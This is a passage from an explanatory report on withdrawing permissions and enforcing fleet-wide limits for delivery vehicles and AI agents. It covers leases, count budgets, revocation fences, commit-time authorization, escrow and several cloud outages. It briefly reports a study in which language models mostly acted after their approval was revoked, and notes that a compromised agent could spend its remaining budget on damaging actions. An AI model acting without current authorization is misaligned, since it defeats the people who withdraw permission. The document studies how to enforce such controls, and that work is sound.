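Parakhin compares four strategies. With immediate notice, the centre sends the withdrawal to every holder at once. With checking on use, the holder asks the centre at intervals whether the permission still stands. With a lease, the permission lasts for a set time, and with a count budget, it lasts for a set number of actions.

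The table gives Parakhin's upper bound for each strategy, where d is the network delay, c is the time between checks and n is the count budget. The last two columns apply the strategies to one delivery vehicle, with a delay of 250 ms, a check every minute, a one-hour lease and a budget of 50 actions.

| Strategy | Upper bound | Parakhin's simulation | Vehicle in contact | Vehicle offline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
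| Immediate notice | v × d | 500 | Usually none | No limit until contact returns |
| Checking on use | v × (d + c) | 2,400 | About 6 | About 6 if a failed check blocks further actions; otherwise no limit |
| Lease | v × L | 6,000 | 360 | 360 |
| Count budget | n | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Immediate notice works best while the link is up, although it spreads a mistaken withdrawal just as quickly. When the device is offline, the bound for immediate notice is no longer useful, because d becomes the length of the partition. Parakhin notes that if a system waits for every acknowledgement, one offline agent can make it hang or fail open. Leases and count budgets keep their bounds because the device can enforce them alone. An operator can send immediate notices to vehicles in contact and rely on leases for the rest.

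### Parakhin's simulation

The simulated figures come from a program that divides time into ticks. One software agent updates sales records at 100 operations a tick, and the authority revokes its credential at tick 0. A message takes 5 ticks, the agent checks its permission every 23 ticks, the lease lasts 60 ticks, and the budget is 50 operations. Parakhin ran each strategy ten times and got the same number every time because nothing in this scenario was random.

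The results match the formulas exactly, but this mostly shows that the program follows them. The match at 2,400 for checking on use depends on changing the network delay to 1 tick. With the stated delay of 5 ticks, the formula gives 2,800. The 120-fold advantage of the count budget over the lease also depends on the chosen values, since a lease of half a tick would have allowed the same 50 operations.

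Count budgets did less well in a second scenario, in which ten banking agents passed permissions down three levels and acted at random and much more slowly. On average, 14.9 unauthorised operations went through with immediate notice, 29.9 with leases, 32.3 with count budgets and 35.3 with checking on use. In a third scenario, the system revoked permissions automatically after a sudden burst of activity. The budget allowed 16 operations and the lease 2,951, but the lease could not expire during the simulation because it lasted 3,000 ticks and the simulation only 300.

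No scenario had more than ten agents or tested a network partition. Parakhin also warns that a compromised agent could use its remaining budget on the most damaging operations available, and that revoking a credential does not erase what the agent has already read.

### Does a count budget remove the effect of speed?

Parakhin's main claim is that a count budget limits unauthorised operations however fast the agent works. This is correct for the number of operations. If a hijacked vehicle starts taking a restricted action every second instead of every ten seconds, a one-hour lease would allow 3,600 actions, while a budget of 50 would still allow 50. This is an advantage if the operator can't predict how fast a compromised device will act.

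But an honest device's speed still determines how long it can work offline. At its normal rate, an offline vehicle uses 50 actions in 500 seconds, a little over eight minutes. It must then stop taking restricted actions, even if the centre never withdrew permission. To keep working for an hour, it needs a budget of 360 actions, which is v × L again, and a vehicle working twice as fast needs 720.

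An agent's speed also matters when it is online. The simulated agent uses its 50 operations in half a tick, and Parakhin assumes that renewing the budget takes one tick. An agent that renewed only when its budget ran out would spend two-thirds of its time waiting. Parakhin puts the overhead at 2%, but that is the share of operations that trigger a renewal, not the share of time spent waiting. To avoid waiting, the agent would have to renew while it still had enough budget for the 100 operations it performs in one tick. A faster agent would need more.

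An operator can combine the two limits, for example by ending a permission after an hour or 400 actions, whichever comes first. An ordinary vehicle would reach the hour first, and a hijacked one that acted every second would stop in under seven minutes. Parakhin advises against time-limited credentials for agents that act more than about ten times a second. The delivery vehicles act a hundred times less often, so a lease suits them reasonably well.

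Restoring a backup could restore actions the device has already used, so its count of actions needs the same kind of one-way hardware counter as the version number of the rules. Copying the agent causes a similar problem. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations*, give the example of an agent with a budget of 100 that produces two successors. If each inherits the full budget, the pair can spend 200. Their design keeps a central ledger that divides the budget between the successors.

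### The CAP theorem

No protocol can both let a vehicle keep working offline and make it obey every withdrawal of permission immediately. This follows from the CAP theorem, which the computer scientist Eric Brewer proposed as a conjecture in 2000. Gilbert and Lynch proved it in *Brewer's Conjecture and the Feasibility of Consistent, Available, Partition-Tolerant Web Services*.

The letters stand for consistency, availability and partition tolerance. A consistent system behaves like a single machine that handles one request at a time, so anyone who reads a value after a change has finished gets the new value. In an available system, every working machine eventually answers every request it receives. A partition-tolerant system keeps its guarantees even if the network loses any number of messages.

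The proof assumes that some system has all three properties and derives a contradiction. In this system, a partition separates the centre from the vehicle, and the stored permission is "allowed". The centre changes it to "withdrawn". Because the system is available, this change must finish without a message from the vehicle.

The vehicle's software then looks up the permission, and availability again requires an answer. Because the vehicle has received no messages, the software cannot tell whether the centre has withdrawn the permission or changed nothing. If nothing had changed, the correct answer would be "allowed", so the software must give that answer in both cases. After the withdrawal that answer is wrong, so the system is not consistent.

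Gilbert and Lynch show that the conflict remains even if every machine has a clock, but a clock does let a machine detect a partition. If every message either arrives within a known time or never arrives, a machine that has waited longer than that can conclude that the message was lost. It can then give correct answers while it has contact and risk an outdated one only during a partition.

### Fail-open and fail-closed

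A fail-open vehicle keeps availability and gives up consistency. A fail-closed vehicle does the opposite because, under the theorem, refusing an action when the centre can't be reached counts as giving no answer.

In the example fleet, each vehicle's link is down for 44 hours a year, and in that time the vehicle attempts almost 16,000 restricted actions. If the vehicles fail closed, they can still drive, but the fleet refuses almost 16 million actions a year, nearly all of them legitimate.

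Suppose instead that the vehicles may keep acting offline for up to an hour, that no outage lasts longer, and that the centre withdraws a permission from each vehicle twice a year. Of those 2,000 withdrawals, about ten will occur while the vehicle is offline, so the fleet takes at most 3,600 unauthorised actions a year. On these figures, failing closed is better only if one unauthorised action does more than about 4,000 times as much harm as one needless refusal. A ratio that high seems plausible for a street with a gas leak but not for a loading bay.

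The calculation assumes that outages and withdrawals are unrelated. A thief can jam a vehicle's radio or cut its antenna cable, so a stolen vehicle is likely to be offline when its owner cancels its permissions. If the vehicle failed open without a time limit, it would keep those permissions for as long as the thief kept it offline.

### Leases and clocks

Leases began as a way to keep copies of files up to date. Gray and Cheriton designed them in *Leases* (1989) so that workstations could reuse fetched files without checking with the server each time. The server issues a lease with each file and, until the lease expires, lets no one change the file without the workstation's approval. Once the lease expires, the workstation has to check with the server before it uses its copy again.

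If the server can't reach a holder, it delays the change until the lease ends. This delay lets the holder safely use its copy during a partition, and it is how a lease fits within the CAP theorem.

A centre that withdraws a vehicle's permission is in the same position as that server. It can record the withdrawal at once, but it can't be sure the withdrawal has taken effect until the vehicle confirms it or the lease ends, which may be too late in an emergency such as a gas leak.

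Shorter leases reduce this delay but increase traffic. In Gray and Cheriton's measurements of file use, the first few seconds of lease length gave most of the saving in traffic. A 10-second lease cut the traffic for checking copies to a tenth of its level with no lease, and total server traffic was only 4.5% higher than with leases that never ended.

The best lease length depends on how often the device uses its permission. A delivery vehicle takes a restricted action once every 10 seconds, so a 10-second lease would save nothing compared with asking the centre each time.

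| Lease term | Renewals for 1,000 vehicles | Most actions after withdrawal, per vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 100 a second | 1 |
| 1 minute | 17 a second | 6 |
| 10 minutes | 1.7 a second | 60 |
| 1 hour | One every 3.6 seconds | 360 |
| 1 day | One every 86 seconds | 8,640 |

These figures assume that each vehicle renews only when its lease ends, so a vehicle that lost contact just before renewing would have almost no time left on its lease. If it renewed a one-hour lease every 30 minutes, it could always work offline for at least half an hour, but this would double the number of renewals, and a withdrawal might still not take effect for a full hour. Vehicles should also spread out their renewals to avoid the kind of overload that slowed Amazon's recovery in October 2025.

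A lease depends on clocks because the server that grants it and the device that holds it both have to measure its term. Gray and Cheriton make the holder's term shorter than the server's by the time the lease takes to arrive plus an allowance for clock error. If a vehicle's clock runs 1% slow and the centre makes no allowance, a one-hour lease lasts 36 seconds too long, enough for three or four extra actions.

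A clock that somebody has set back is more dangerous, because it could extend a lease indefinitely. The vehicle should therefore use a timer that only counts forward, starting when the vehicle sends the renewal request. The timer doesn't need to match the time of day on the centre's clock, as long as both run at nearly the same rate. If the vehicle restarts and loses the timer, it should treat the lease as over.

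The centre needs a record of its leases too. Gray and Cheriton's server has to honour the leases it granted before a crash. The simplest way is to store the longest term it has granted and, after the crash, delay every change by that much. A centre that had issued even one day-long lease would have to wait a day before making any change.

### Heartbeat credentials

A heartbeat credential is in effect a very short lease that the centre renews with each heartbeat. To withdraw permission, the centre stops sending heartbeats. It doesn't have to deliver a withdrawal message, so an attacker who blocks the link only makes the permission end sooner.

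If a vehicle's credential expires after 30 seconds without contact, the vehicle could take at most three unauthorised actions while offline. The drawback is that the vehicle can't distinguish a withdrawal from a lost connection, so a one-minute failure at the centre would also suspend restricted actions across the whole fleet.

Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, modelled ten ways of sending withdrawals to 1,000 gateways, the enforcement points that let an agent's requests through to its tools. In one test, a fault kept withdrawals from reaching a fifth of the gateways. A fail-closed check on every request required 600 messages per gateway and caused a 20% loss of availability. Heartbeats required only 12 messages, which still exceeded the study's limit, and left no record that a particular withdrawal had taken effect.

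The design that did best in this test sent notices directly and let gateways pass missed ones to each other, but it also exceeded the message limit when the fault cut off half the gateways. Similarly, a van returning from a depot could pass a signed withdrawal by short-range radio to another van that had lost its mobile connection. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that no design can inform a completely isolated device.

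### When the centre can't tell whether a withdrawal worked

A withdrawal may have no effect even after it is delivered. Liu and colleagues divide the process into six stages: the issuer records the withdrawal, queues a message, and gets an acknowledgement; the receiver stores the message; every gateway must apply the withdrawal; and no forbidden action must take effect.

Researchers tested the gap between storing a withdrawal of permission and applying it on 16 cloud machines, with two receivers that each served four gateways. Both receivers acknowledged and stored the withdrawal, but a deliberate network fault stopped one from passing it on to its gateways. In every trial, 112 of 225 forbidden calls still took effect. That share reflects how the team had assigned calls to gateways, not how often such faults happen. After the team removed the fault, the gateways refused all 225 calls.

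On a vehicle, the radio unit could acknowledge a withdrawal that never reaches the software controlling the motors. As with a new rule set, the centre should wait until the software that applies the change confirms it. Liu and colleagues argue that even this confirmation is not proof, since a gateway may have let an action through before confirming the change.

An action that a device has started may also continue in another system after the device loses its permission. Suppose a vehicle books a loading bay, and the building's system schedules the gate to open at three o'clock. The centre cancels the vehicle's permission at half past two, and the vehicle confirms the cancellation. The gate may still open, because the building's system already has the instruction.

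Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, study the queued messages, scheduled jobs, reservations and credentials passed to other agents that an agent may leave behind. Their protocol first stops the issuer from granting anything more under the old permission. It then places a "fence" at every service that could carry out an action, which makes the service reject later requests under that permission. Each service must also account for what it accepted before the fence.

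The protocol can reach three verdicts. "Quiescent" means that the old permission can cause no further protected action. "Not quiescent" means that the centre has evidence of something still open, such as an undelivered message. "Indeterminate" means that the evidence is incomplete. Zhu and Wang prove that no observer can reliably tell the first two apart if a service reveals neither what it is holding nor whether it has a working fence. The protocol never treats an indeterminate result as success because of a timeout or a partition.

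Their test program ran 17 cases on a local computer, without any outside service. An action the agent had already scheduled still went through when the agent only acknowledged a cancellation, and also when the issuer ended the permission but no fence was in place. With a fence, the service rejected the action. The two cases with missing evidence were indeterminate, as intended. These results show that the program follows its design, but companies would still have to build fences into their own services.

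"Indeterminate" is often the only accurate status for an offline vehicle. Suppose a vehicle renews a one-hour lease at noon and loses contact at 12:05, and the centre withdraws its permission at 12:10. The vehicle may take up to 300 further restricted actions, or it may take none because its battery is flat, and the centre cannot tell which.

If the centre trusts the vehicle to enforce the lease, it can treat the permission as over shortly after one o'clock, allowing for clock error. This differs from giving up on a reply after 50 minutes, because the vehicle itself stops when the lease ends. The centre still can't tell how many actions the vehicle took until the vehicle reconnects and sends its log. The building's gate needs a separate check.

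Withdrawing one permission may also leave another in force. The delivery robot in an earlier example had permissions from both its owner and the building it was visiting. Zhu and Wang allow work to continue under a second permission only if that permission is sufficient on its own and the system explicitly switches the work to it. Without that switch, the robot could keep using the cancelled permission while appearing to rely on the other.

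### Checking permission at the moment of action

A fence works because it checks the request at the service that would carry it out. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) develops this idea into a general method called commit-time authorization. An agent often reads an approval, prepares a request and sends it later. If somebody withdraws the approval in between, a check made at the start is out of date.

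The method moves the decisive check to the moment when the service makes the change permanent. The service checks the permission and makes the change in one indivisible step, so no withdrawal can take effect between the two. The permission must be in force and cover this exact action, and the facts it depended on must still hold.

All the evidence that a change is permitted has to come from one approval. Suppose somebody approves a change to version 7 of a document. After the document moves to version 8, somebody approves the change to that version but later withdraws the approval. A careless check might combine the first approval, which is still live, with the current version number from the second, and allow a change to version 8 that nobody currently approves.

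Santos-Grueiro tested the method with coding agents that had to publish their work after approval had been revoked. A service that checked only whether the files had changed published all twelve revoked releases, while the protected service published none. The extra check added less than a millisecond on average to requests that took about 50 milliseconds.

Relying on the agent to check whether it still has permission is a much weaker safeguard. In another part of the study, five language models knew the rule about approvals. When they weren't told of a change, all five mostly went ahead without authority, even when they could have looked up the current status. Timely notices prevented nearly all such actions by three of the models but fewer by the other two.

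Commit-time checks can stop an offline vehicle from acting if the service the vehicle needs is online. Suppose the vehicle has lost its mobile connection but can still reach a loading-bay lock by Bluetooth, and the lock has its own connection to the centre. The lock can check the current permission and stay locked, even though the vehicle hasn't received the withdrawal and its own copy still reads "allowed".

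If the lock is also offline, it has only another stored copy. When one body grants approval and another runs the service, Santos-Grueiro uses a reservation that covers a single action and expires soon after. The lock could accept this reservation without contacting the centre, but the centre might be unable to cancel it before it expired. The method refuses the action if evidence is missing, which is safe for a document but could leave a vehicle waiting at a gate.

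Many of a vehicle's actions involve no outside service. When an offline vehicle turns into a pedestrian street, only its onboard equipment can block the turn, and that equipment can't receive the withdrawal. A city could install a retractable bollard with its own connection that checks each vehicle's permission on arrival. On a street without one, an offline vehicle can keep entering after its permission is withdrawn, until its lease or count budget runs out.

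## Rules that no single device can check

A vehicle can check a speed cap with its own speedometer. If every vehicle in the example fleet of 1,000 keeps to 20 km/h in pedestrian streets, the whole fleet complies, even when vehicles cannot reach the centre. Other rules apply to the fleet as a whole, such as a total budget, a limit on how many vehicles can be in one place, or a ban on two vehicles doing the same job. Cities already send operators of shared vehicles both types of rule in machine-readable form. *The Policy API*, documentation from the software vendor Vianova, covers how many vehicles may operate as well as where people may park and ride them.

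Suppose a city allows the fleet 5,000 kerb stops an hour. If vehicle i drives at speed sᵢ and makes xᵢ stops in an hour, the two rules are

speed cap: sᵢ ≤ 20 for every vehicle i

kerb limit: x₁ + x₂ + … + x₁₀₀₀ ≤ 5,000

Vehicle 417 has x₄₁₇ but needs messages to get the other 999 numbers. These numbers are part of the shared state Σ in the policy function described earlier, and an offline vehicle's copy of Σ is out of date. The fleet can therefore break the kerb limit even if every vehicle runs approved software and correctly applies the latest rules. Valid attestations from all 1,000 vehicles would not reveal the problem.

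### The kerb-stop limit

The simplest solution is to allow each vehicle five stops, set in advance. The fleet then can't exceed 5,000 stops, however many vehicles lose contact. But if 400 vehicles are idle, their 2,000 stops go unused, and the other 600 can make only 3,000.

Alternatively, the centre can keep a shared count and approve each stop until the total reaches 5,000, so that no part of the limit is reserved for idle vehicles. But suppose 100 vehicles go offline and each makes 20 stops that the centre doesn't count. The other 900 can still use the full 5,000, so the total can reach 7,000. The operator could forbid offline vehicles from making kerb stops, but those 100 vehicles would then make no deliveries.

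The centre could also combine the methods, giving each vehicle two stops in advance and keeping 3,000 in a shared pool. The table shows the most stops the fleet could make in an hour under each method, assuming offline vehicles have no contact for the whole hour and make up to 20 stops each unless the method allows fewer.

| Method | 400 idle, none offline | 100 offline | All 1,000 offline |
|---|---|---|---|
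| Five each in advance | 3,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Shared count; offline vehicles keep stopping | 5,000 | 7,000 | 20,000 |
| Shared count; offline vehicles make no stops | 5,000 | 5,000 | 0 |
| Two each in advance, 3,000 shared | 4,200 | 5,000 | 2,000 |

Giving devices a small share of the stops in advance is enough if links fail one at a time, but if the centre fails, the whole fleet has only those stops to use.

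### Invariant confluence

Bailis, Fekete and colleagues (2014), in *Coordination Avoidance in Database Systems (Extended Version)*, worked out which rules a system can keep without coordination, that is, without making one operation wait for another. An invariant is a condition that the data must always satisfy. Suppose two copies of the data start from the same valid state, each changes in ways that leave it valid, and the system then merges them. If the merged data is valid in every such case, the operations are invariant confluent with respect to that invariant.

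Their theorem is that a system can, without coordination, keep a rule, respond to every request and eventually bring its copies into agreement if and only if its operations are invariant confluent. The proof that this condition is sufficient shows how to build such a system. Each copy checks its own changes, and merging can't create a violation. The proof that the condition is necessary resembles that of the CAP theorem, since a machine that is cut off can't detect whether another has made a conflicting change.

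The kerb limit fails this test. Suppose the count is 4,999 when two vehicles lose contact, and each then makes one stop. Each vehicle's copy now shows 5,000, which is valid, but the merged count is 5,001.

Offline vehicles can guarantee that every incident report has a unique number, provided that they may choose the numbers. Vehicle 417 can label its reports 417-1, 417-2 and so on, and no other vehicle will use those labels. They can't guarantee uniqueness if vehicles can demand a particular number, because two might demand the same one. Nor can they guarantee that no two vehicles do the same job, because two offline vehicles can both claim job 83.

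Whether a vehicle can safely act offline depends on the operation as well as the rule. It can cancel a stop it has booked without breaking the kerb limit, because cancelling only lowers the count, but it cannot safely add one. When a rule sets a minimum instead, increases are safe and decreases are not. For example, if each district must keep at least one vehicle on standby, two offline vehicles may both leave because each has a record of the other on standby.

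Many business rules need no coordination. Bailis and colleagues examined TPC-C, a standard database test modelled on a wholesale supplier, and found that ten of its twelve rules needed none. The other two required consecutive order numbers. But the analysis covers only rules that somebody has written down. If the operator sets a limit of 5,000 stops an hour but forgets to limit stops per street, the fleet could make all 5,000 in the same street.

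### Escrow

Because the kerb limit fails the test, vehicles have to coordinate at some point, but they can do it before they need to stop. Escrow allows this by treating the distance between a count and its limit as a stock of rights and dividing them among the machines. *Extending Eventually Consistent Cloud Databases for Enforcing Numeric Invariants* (Balegas, Serra and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a counter that stands at 40 and must not fall below 10. The system has 30 rights to subtract one, so each of three data centres can receive ten and use them without contacting the others.

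Giving each vehicle five kerb stops is the simplest form of escrow. Balegas and colleagues also let machines transfer rights, which recovers much of the waste. A machine running low requests half the difference between its stock and that of a better-supplied machine. A vehicle with one stop left could request two from an idle vehicle with five, leaving each with three. If the 400 idle vehicles each kept one stop in case of a new job, the others could use 1,600 of the 2,000 stops that would otherwise be wasted.

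The transfers are safe even if messages arrive late, because a vehicle subtracts the stops it gives away from its own stock before the recipient learns of them. Its count of its own stock may be too low while a transfer to it is on the way, but never too high. The vehicle also must not answer the same request twice.

Balegas and colleagues tested their design on three Amazon data centres with a counter that started at 6,000. With ordinary counters, each client read the value and subtracted from it if it was positive. Together they subtracted more than the limit allowed, and the excess grew with the number of clients. With escrow, they never exceeded the limit. Most operations were fast, but a machine that had used up its share had to wait for a transfer, and this happened more often as the total approached the limit.

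During a partition, vehicles can use the stops they hold but can't transfer any across it. Zhu and Wang (2026) prove in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* that no protocol can remove this restriction for AI agents that share a budget. If two isolated agents must both be free to spend the same unassigned unit, nothing can guarantee that they won't both spend it.

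Advance shares also make a limit harder to lower. If the city cuts the kerb limit to 4,000 partway through the hour, the centre has to take back 1,000 stops that vehicles already hold. It can't take any from the offline vehicles, so the others have to give up more, and they may not have enough unused stops left.

To limit how many vehicles may be in one place, the centre needs to issue rights that vehicles can return. For a street with room for five, it could issue five tokens, which vehicles take before entering and give back after leaving. If a vehicle leaves while offline, its place stays empty until it reconnects. An expiry time on the token would free the place sooner, but if the vehicle had broken down in the street, the centre could then admit a sixth vehicle.

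Drone operators face this problem. They submit planned flight paths to a central database, which accepts a new plan if it doesn't conflict with an active one, as Liu, Zhou and colleagues describe in *Strategic Deconfliction of Unmanned Aircraft Based on Hexagonal Tessellation and Integer Programming*. An automated test by InterUSS, an open-source project for drone traffic management, submits an overlapping plan without the version number of the existing one. The database must reject the plan and return the ones it conflicts with. An operator therefore can't reserve airspace using outdated traffic information. A drone that loses contact after its plan is accepted keeps its reserved airspace as long as it follows the plan.

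### Two approvals based on the same total

The fleet can exceed a shared limit even when every vehicle is online. Peng and Wu (2026), in *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems*, describe a team of AI agents that has spent 9 credits of its daily limit of 10. Two agents each ask to transfer one credit from a different account. The software approves both requests because it checks each against the old total of 9, so the team spends 11. An ordinary check for conflicting writes may miss the problem because the two transfers change different accounts. A cap on the size of each transfer would not have this weakness, since checking it requires no running total.

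The kerb count has the same gap if the centre approves a stop when a vehicle requests it but counts it only when the vehicle parks. At 5,000 stops an hour, if vehicles take 10 seconds to park, about 14 approved stops are uncounted at any moment, so the fleet can exceed the limit by about that many.

Peng and Wu propose a standard of correctness called policy-state serialisability. Policy state is the shared information on which the rules depend, such as the amount already spent. A system meets the standard if its results could have come from running the actions one at a time in some order, with each action checked against the policy state immediately before it takes effect. Refused actions must change nothing, and an action that finished before another began must come earlier in the order. The two transfers fail this standard because, in either order, the total would have been 10 when the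 system checked the second. *CoAgent* (2026) sets a similar goal for agents that edit the same code or repair the same computer cluster, but applies it to everything the agents read and change.

Peng and Wu's prototype, MasuGate, requires each rule to declare which shared information it reads and each action to declare what it changes. It locks that information from the check until the action finishes, while actions that use other information continue in parallel. In one test, agents attempted 256 transfers from a budget with room for 50. Two systems that checked the total without locking it let through about 80 on average, while MasuGate let through exactly 50. A single lock on everything also let through exactly 50, but it was slower when actions took time. In a separate test with 10 ms of work per action, MasuGate completed 86 actions a second, compared with 53 for the single lock.

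A person's approval can go out of date in the same way while the request waits for an answer. MasuGate can recheck the total after the person approves, which keeps the team within budget but may invalidate the approval. In a test where requests competed for the same budget, rechecking invalidated every pending approval, while reserving the money before asking the person preserved all of them. A vehicle could similarly reserve a kerb stop when it plans its route.

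The limit can also change between approval and action, so the system should check it at the moment of action, as in the commit-time checks described earlier. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) uses such a check to reject a trading order if the agent's trading limit shrank while the order was queued. Shajari tested the check only with simulated trading.

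Like any enforcement point, MasuGate can't protect against changes that bypass it, such as an employee editing the budget directly in the database. The tests used scripted workloads and a single database, with no partitions. An offline vehicle can't lock a count held at the centre, so the centre must still set aside stops for it beforehand.

### What reconciliation can repair

When vehicles reconnect, the centre has to combine their records with its own, which engineers call reconciliation. Doing this carelessly can hide a violation. In the earlier case of two offline vehicles, each vehicle's copy of the count shows 5,000 after it makes one extra stop. If the system keeps only the most recent copy, the final count is 5,000 and the fleet appears to have complied. Keeping a separate tally for each vehicle avoids this, because the tallies add up to 5,001.

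Once the centre has a correct total, it can return unused stops to the pool and cancel duplicate jobs that nobody has started. If the city agrees, the operator can also pay for the extra stops or make fewer in the next hour. But none of this undoes the 2,000 extra stops or the delay to an ambulance that they blocked. Similarly, Zhu and Wang point out that refunding a duplicate purchase doesn't change the fact that the agents exceeded their budget, and that the refund may itself fail or cost money.

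Reconciling too early can cause a new violation. Zhu and Wang describe two agents that may each make one payment. Agent A sends its payment request, but the reply gets lost. The controller treats A as failed and transfers its permission to B, which has already made its own payment. B makes a second payment, A's original request then goes through, and the agents have made three payments with permission for two. Waiting longer would not remove the risk, because the controller receives no reply whether the payment failed or only the reply was lost.

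Zhu and Wang's solution keeps an uncertain payment charged to the budget until there is proof of what happened. If no proof arrives, the system writes the amount off permanently. They checked the design with formal models and crash tests on two local processes, not in a working business.

The fleet's centre should therefore not reassign a vehicle's kerb stops just because the vehicle is offline. If 100 vehicles go offline with five stops each, the centre treats all 500 as used. If the vehicles reconnect within the hour and report using 320 stops, the centre can release the other 180. Unused stops expire at the end of the hour anyway, provided that the vehicles' clocks are right. A yearly budget resets much less often, so money allocated to a lost device could stay out of use for months.

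The choice of method therefore depends partly on whether anyone can remedy a violation afterwards. If the city would accept payment for extra kerb stops, the operator could let offline vehicles make a few uncounted ones. If a bridge can safely carry only ten vehicles, each vehicle needs to reserve a place before driving onto it, because counting them afterwards can't prevent an overload.

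## When the centre sends out a faulty rule

To enforce a limit on a whole fleet, the centre has to give every device the same rule, so a mistake in the rule also reaches every device. Google's cloud service failed this way on 12 June 2025. Google sets quotas on how much of the service each customer may use. Like the kerb-stop limit, these quotas are shared limits that no single site can check alone.

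### The Google Cloud outage of June 2025

Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a status page from one of Google's customers, reproduces Google's incident report. A program called Service Control checks whether each request to the cloud is authorised and within quota. Each region runs its own copy, which uses policies stored in a regional database. The databases copy any policy change to all the other regions within seconds.

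On 29 May Google added code to Service Control for a new kind of quota check. The code could not handle missing values and had no feature flag, a switch that lets engineers turn on new code for a few projects at a time. It did have a "red button" for turning the check off.

At about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time on 12 June, a policy with blank fields entered the database and spread worldwide. The new code tried to use a value that did not exist, and Service Control crashed in every region. Each time it restarted, it read the same policy and crashed again.

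Engineers began investigating within two minutes and found the cause within ten. The red button was ready after about 25 minutes and reached every region within 40. Smaller regions recovered first. In us-central1, one of the larger regions, so many copies of Service Control restarted together that they overloaded the database they depended on. The copies did not wait a random time before retrying, the precaution described earlier for vehicles. Engineers had to limit the restarts, and full recovery there took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes.

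Customers could do little in the meantime. The software company GitLab ran its services in three Google zones so it could move traffic if one failed. According to GitLab's *Incident Review* (2025), all three failed equally. Google's support console was down, and its status page showed no problem for about an hour. GitLab also lost some of its monitoring data because it stored that data with Google.

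### Why the staged release missed the fault

Google had released the new code region by region, so that a crash in one region would warn engineers before the code reached the next. But the faulty part ran only when a policy used the new check, and for two weeks no policy did. On 12 June, Google released a policy that triggered the fault, and it sent that policy to every region at once.

With a feature flag, the new check would have stayed off when the policy arrived. Google would have turned it on for internal projects first, and concluded in its report that this would have exposed the fault.

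A staged release catches a fault only if something triggers it during an early stage. If a share q of actions triggers the fault, and the vehicles in a stage take n actions, then

chance of triggering the fault = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

Ten vehicles from the example fleet take 3,600 restricted actions in an hour. This gives them a 97% chance of triggering a fault that affects one action in 1,000, but only a 30% chance if it affects one in 10,000. The fault in Google's code affected no actions during the staged release (q = 0), so waiting longer between regions would not have helped.

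### CrowdStrike and Cloudflare

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out an update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, according to a Microsoft estimate in TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*. The update contained new rules for detecting attacks. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that rules of this type could refer to 21 values, but the program on each computer supplied only 20. Earlier rules had accepted anything as the 21st value, so the program never looked for it. One of the new rules required a particular 21st value, so the program read past the end of its list and Windows crashed.

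Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites, had a similar failure on 18 November 2025. It uses a machine-learning model to estimate whether a request comes from a bot, and every few minutes it sends its servers a file listing the features the model should use. Cloudflare (2025) traced the failure to a change in database permissions, which filled the file with duplicates. The file normally listed about 60 features, and the program that read it could accept at most 200. When the list exceeded that limit, the program crashed.

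At first only part of the database had the new permissions, so good and bad files alternated. The network kept recovering and failing again, which led engineers to suspect an attack.

| | Google Cloud | CrowdStrike | Cloudflare |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the centre sent | A quota policy with blank fields | A detection rule that used a 21st value | An oversized feature file |
| Weakness in the receiving program | Could not handle missing values | Did not check the length of its list | Could not handle a file over the limit |
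| What crashed | Google's servers | Customers' computers | Cloudflare's servers |
| Recovery | Began within 40 minutes; up to 2 hours 40 minutes in a large region | About 99% of the software's installations back online by 29 July | Mostly within about three hours |

All three companies sent out data without the staged release they would now require. Data can be as dangerous as new code because it can make a program run instructions it has never run before.

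The failures had different causes. Google's policy was malformed. CrowdStrike's rule matched the company's written definition but failed because the program on the computers did not match it. At Cloudflare, an automatic query produced the file, so nobody had decided to send out anything unusual.

For a fleet, where the software crashes matters most. Google and Cloudflare could repair their own servers. CrowdStrike's software loads early when Windows starts, and many computers kept crashing and restarting, so it was hard to send them a fix over the network. A vehicle whose software keeps crashing is hard to fix remotely for the same reason, and it may also be blocking a road.

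### Caution and speed

Suppose the centre releases a new rule set to 1% of the example fleet, then to 10% an hour later, and to all 1,000 vehicles an hour after that. A fault caught in the first stage affects only ten vehicles. But 90 vehicles keep the old rules for one hour and 900 keep them for two. At 360 restricted actions an hour each, that allows up to

(90 × 1 + 900 × 2) × 360 = 680,400 actions under the old rules

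Most of these actions would be legal under either version. If the new rules would have blocked one in 10,000, the delay allows 68 forbidden actions. But suppose one release in 100 has a fault that strands every vehicle it reaches. Releasing to everyone at once would then strand an average of ten vehicles per release. A staged release that always caught the fault in the first stage would strand an average of 0.1.

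On these figures, staging is worthwhile if stranding one vehicle is more than about seven times as harmful as one forbidden action. That is probably true of a new loading-bay rule but not of a ban on entering streets with a gas leak. The average also understates the case for staging, because a faulty rule released to every vehicle immediately would strand all 1,000 at once.

Shorter stages reduce the conflict. Cloudflare's automated tests detected its November fault three minutes after the first errors, and Google's engineers responded even faster. A fault that crashes software as soon as it reads a rule will show up in less than an hour. With five minutes between stages, the fleet would take at most 56,700 actions under the old rules. But rarer faults would be more likely to get through, since ten vehicles take only 300 actions in five minutes.

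The centre can also send an emergency rule to the nearest vehicles first. A vehicle 6 km from a gas leak needs at least ten minutes to reach it at 10 metres a second, so the centre could send the ban immediately to vehicles within 6 km, watch them for five minutes, and then send it to the rest. This might not meet California's two-minute deadline.

The software that enforces the stages can fail too. In May 2025 a mistaken change to Google's system for managing virtual machines spread rapidly because the checks meant to slow it down did not trigger. According to Google Cloud's *Google Compute Engine (GCE) issue impacting multiple dependent GCP services across zones* (2025), reversing the change took 26 minutes, but engineers began more than six hours after the first alert. A rollback, which means returning to an earlier version, can be fast, but engineers must first know what to reverse.

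Some faults don't crash the software. During Cloudflare's November failure, an older version of its software kept running but gave every request a bot score of zero, so websites that blocked bots could turn away real visitors. A vehicle that read a blank speed limit as "no limit" might look like an improvement because its deliveries would arrive early. The first ten vehicles should therefore also run the old rules in the flag-only mode described earlier, so staff can check whether they intended each difference.

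### Validation and the last working version

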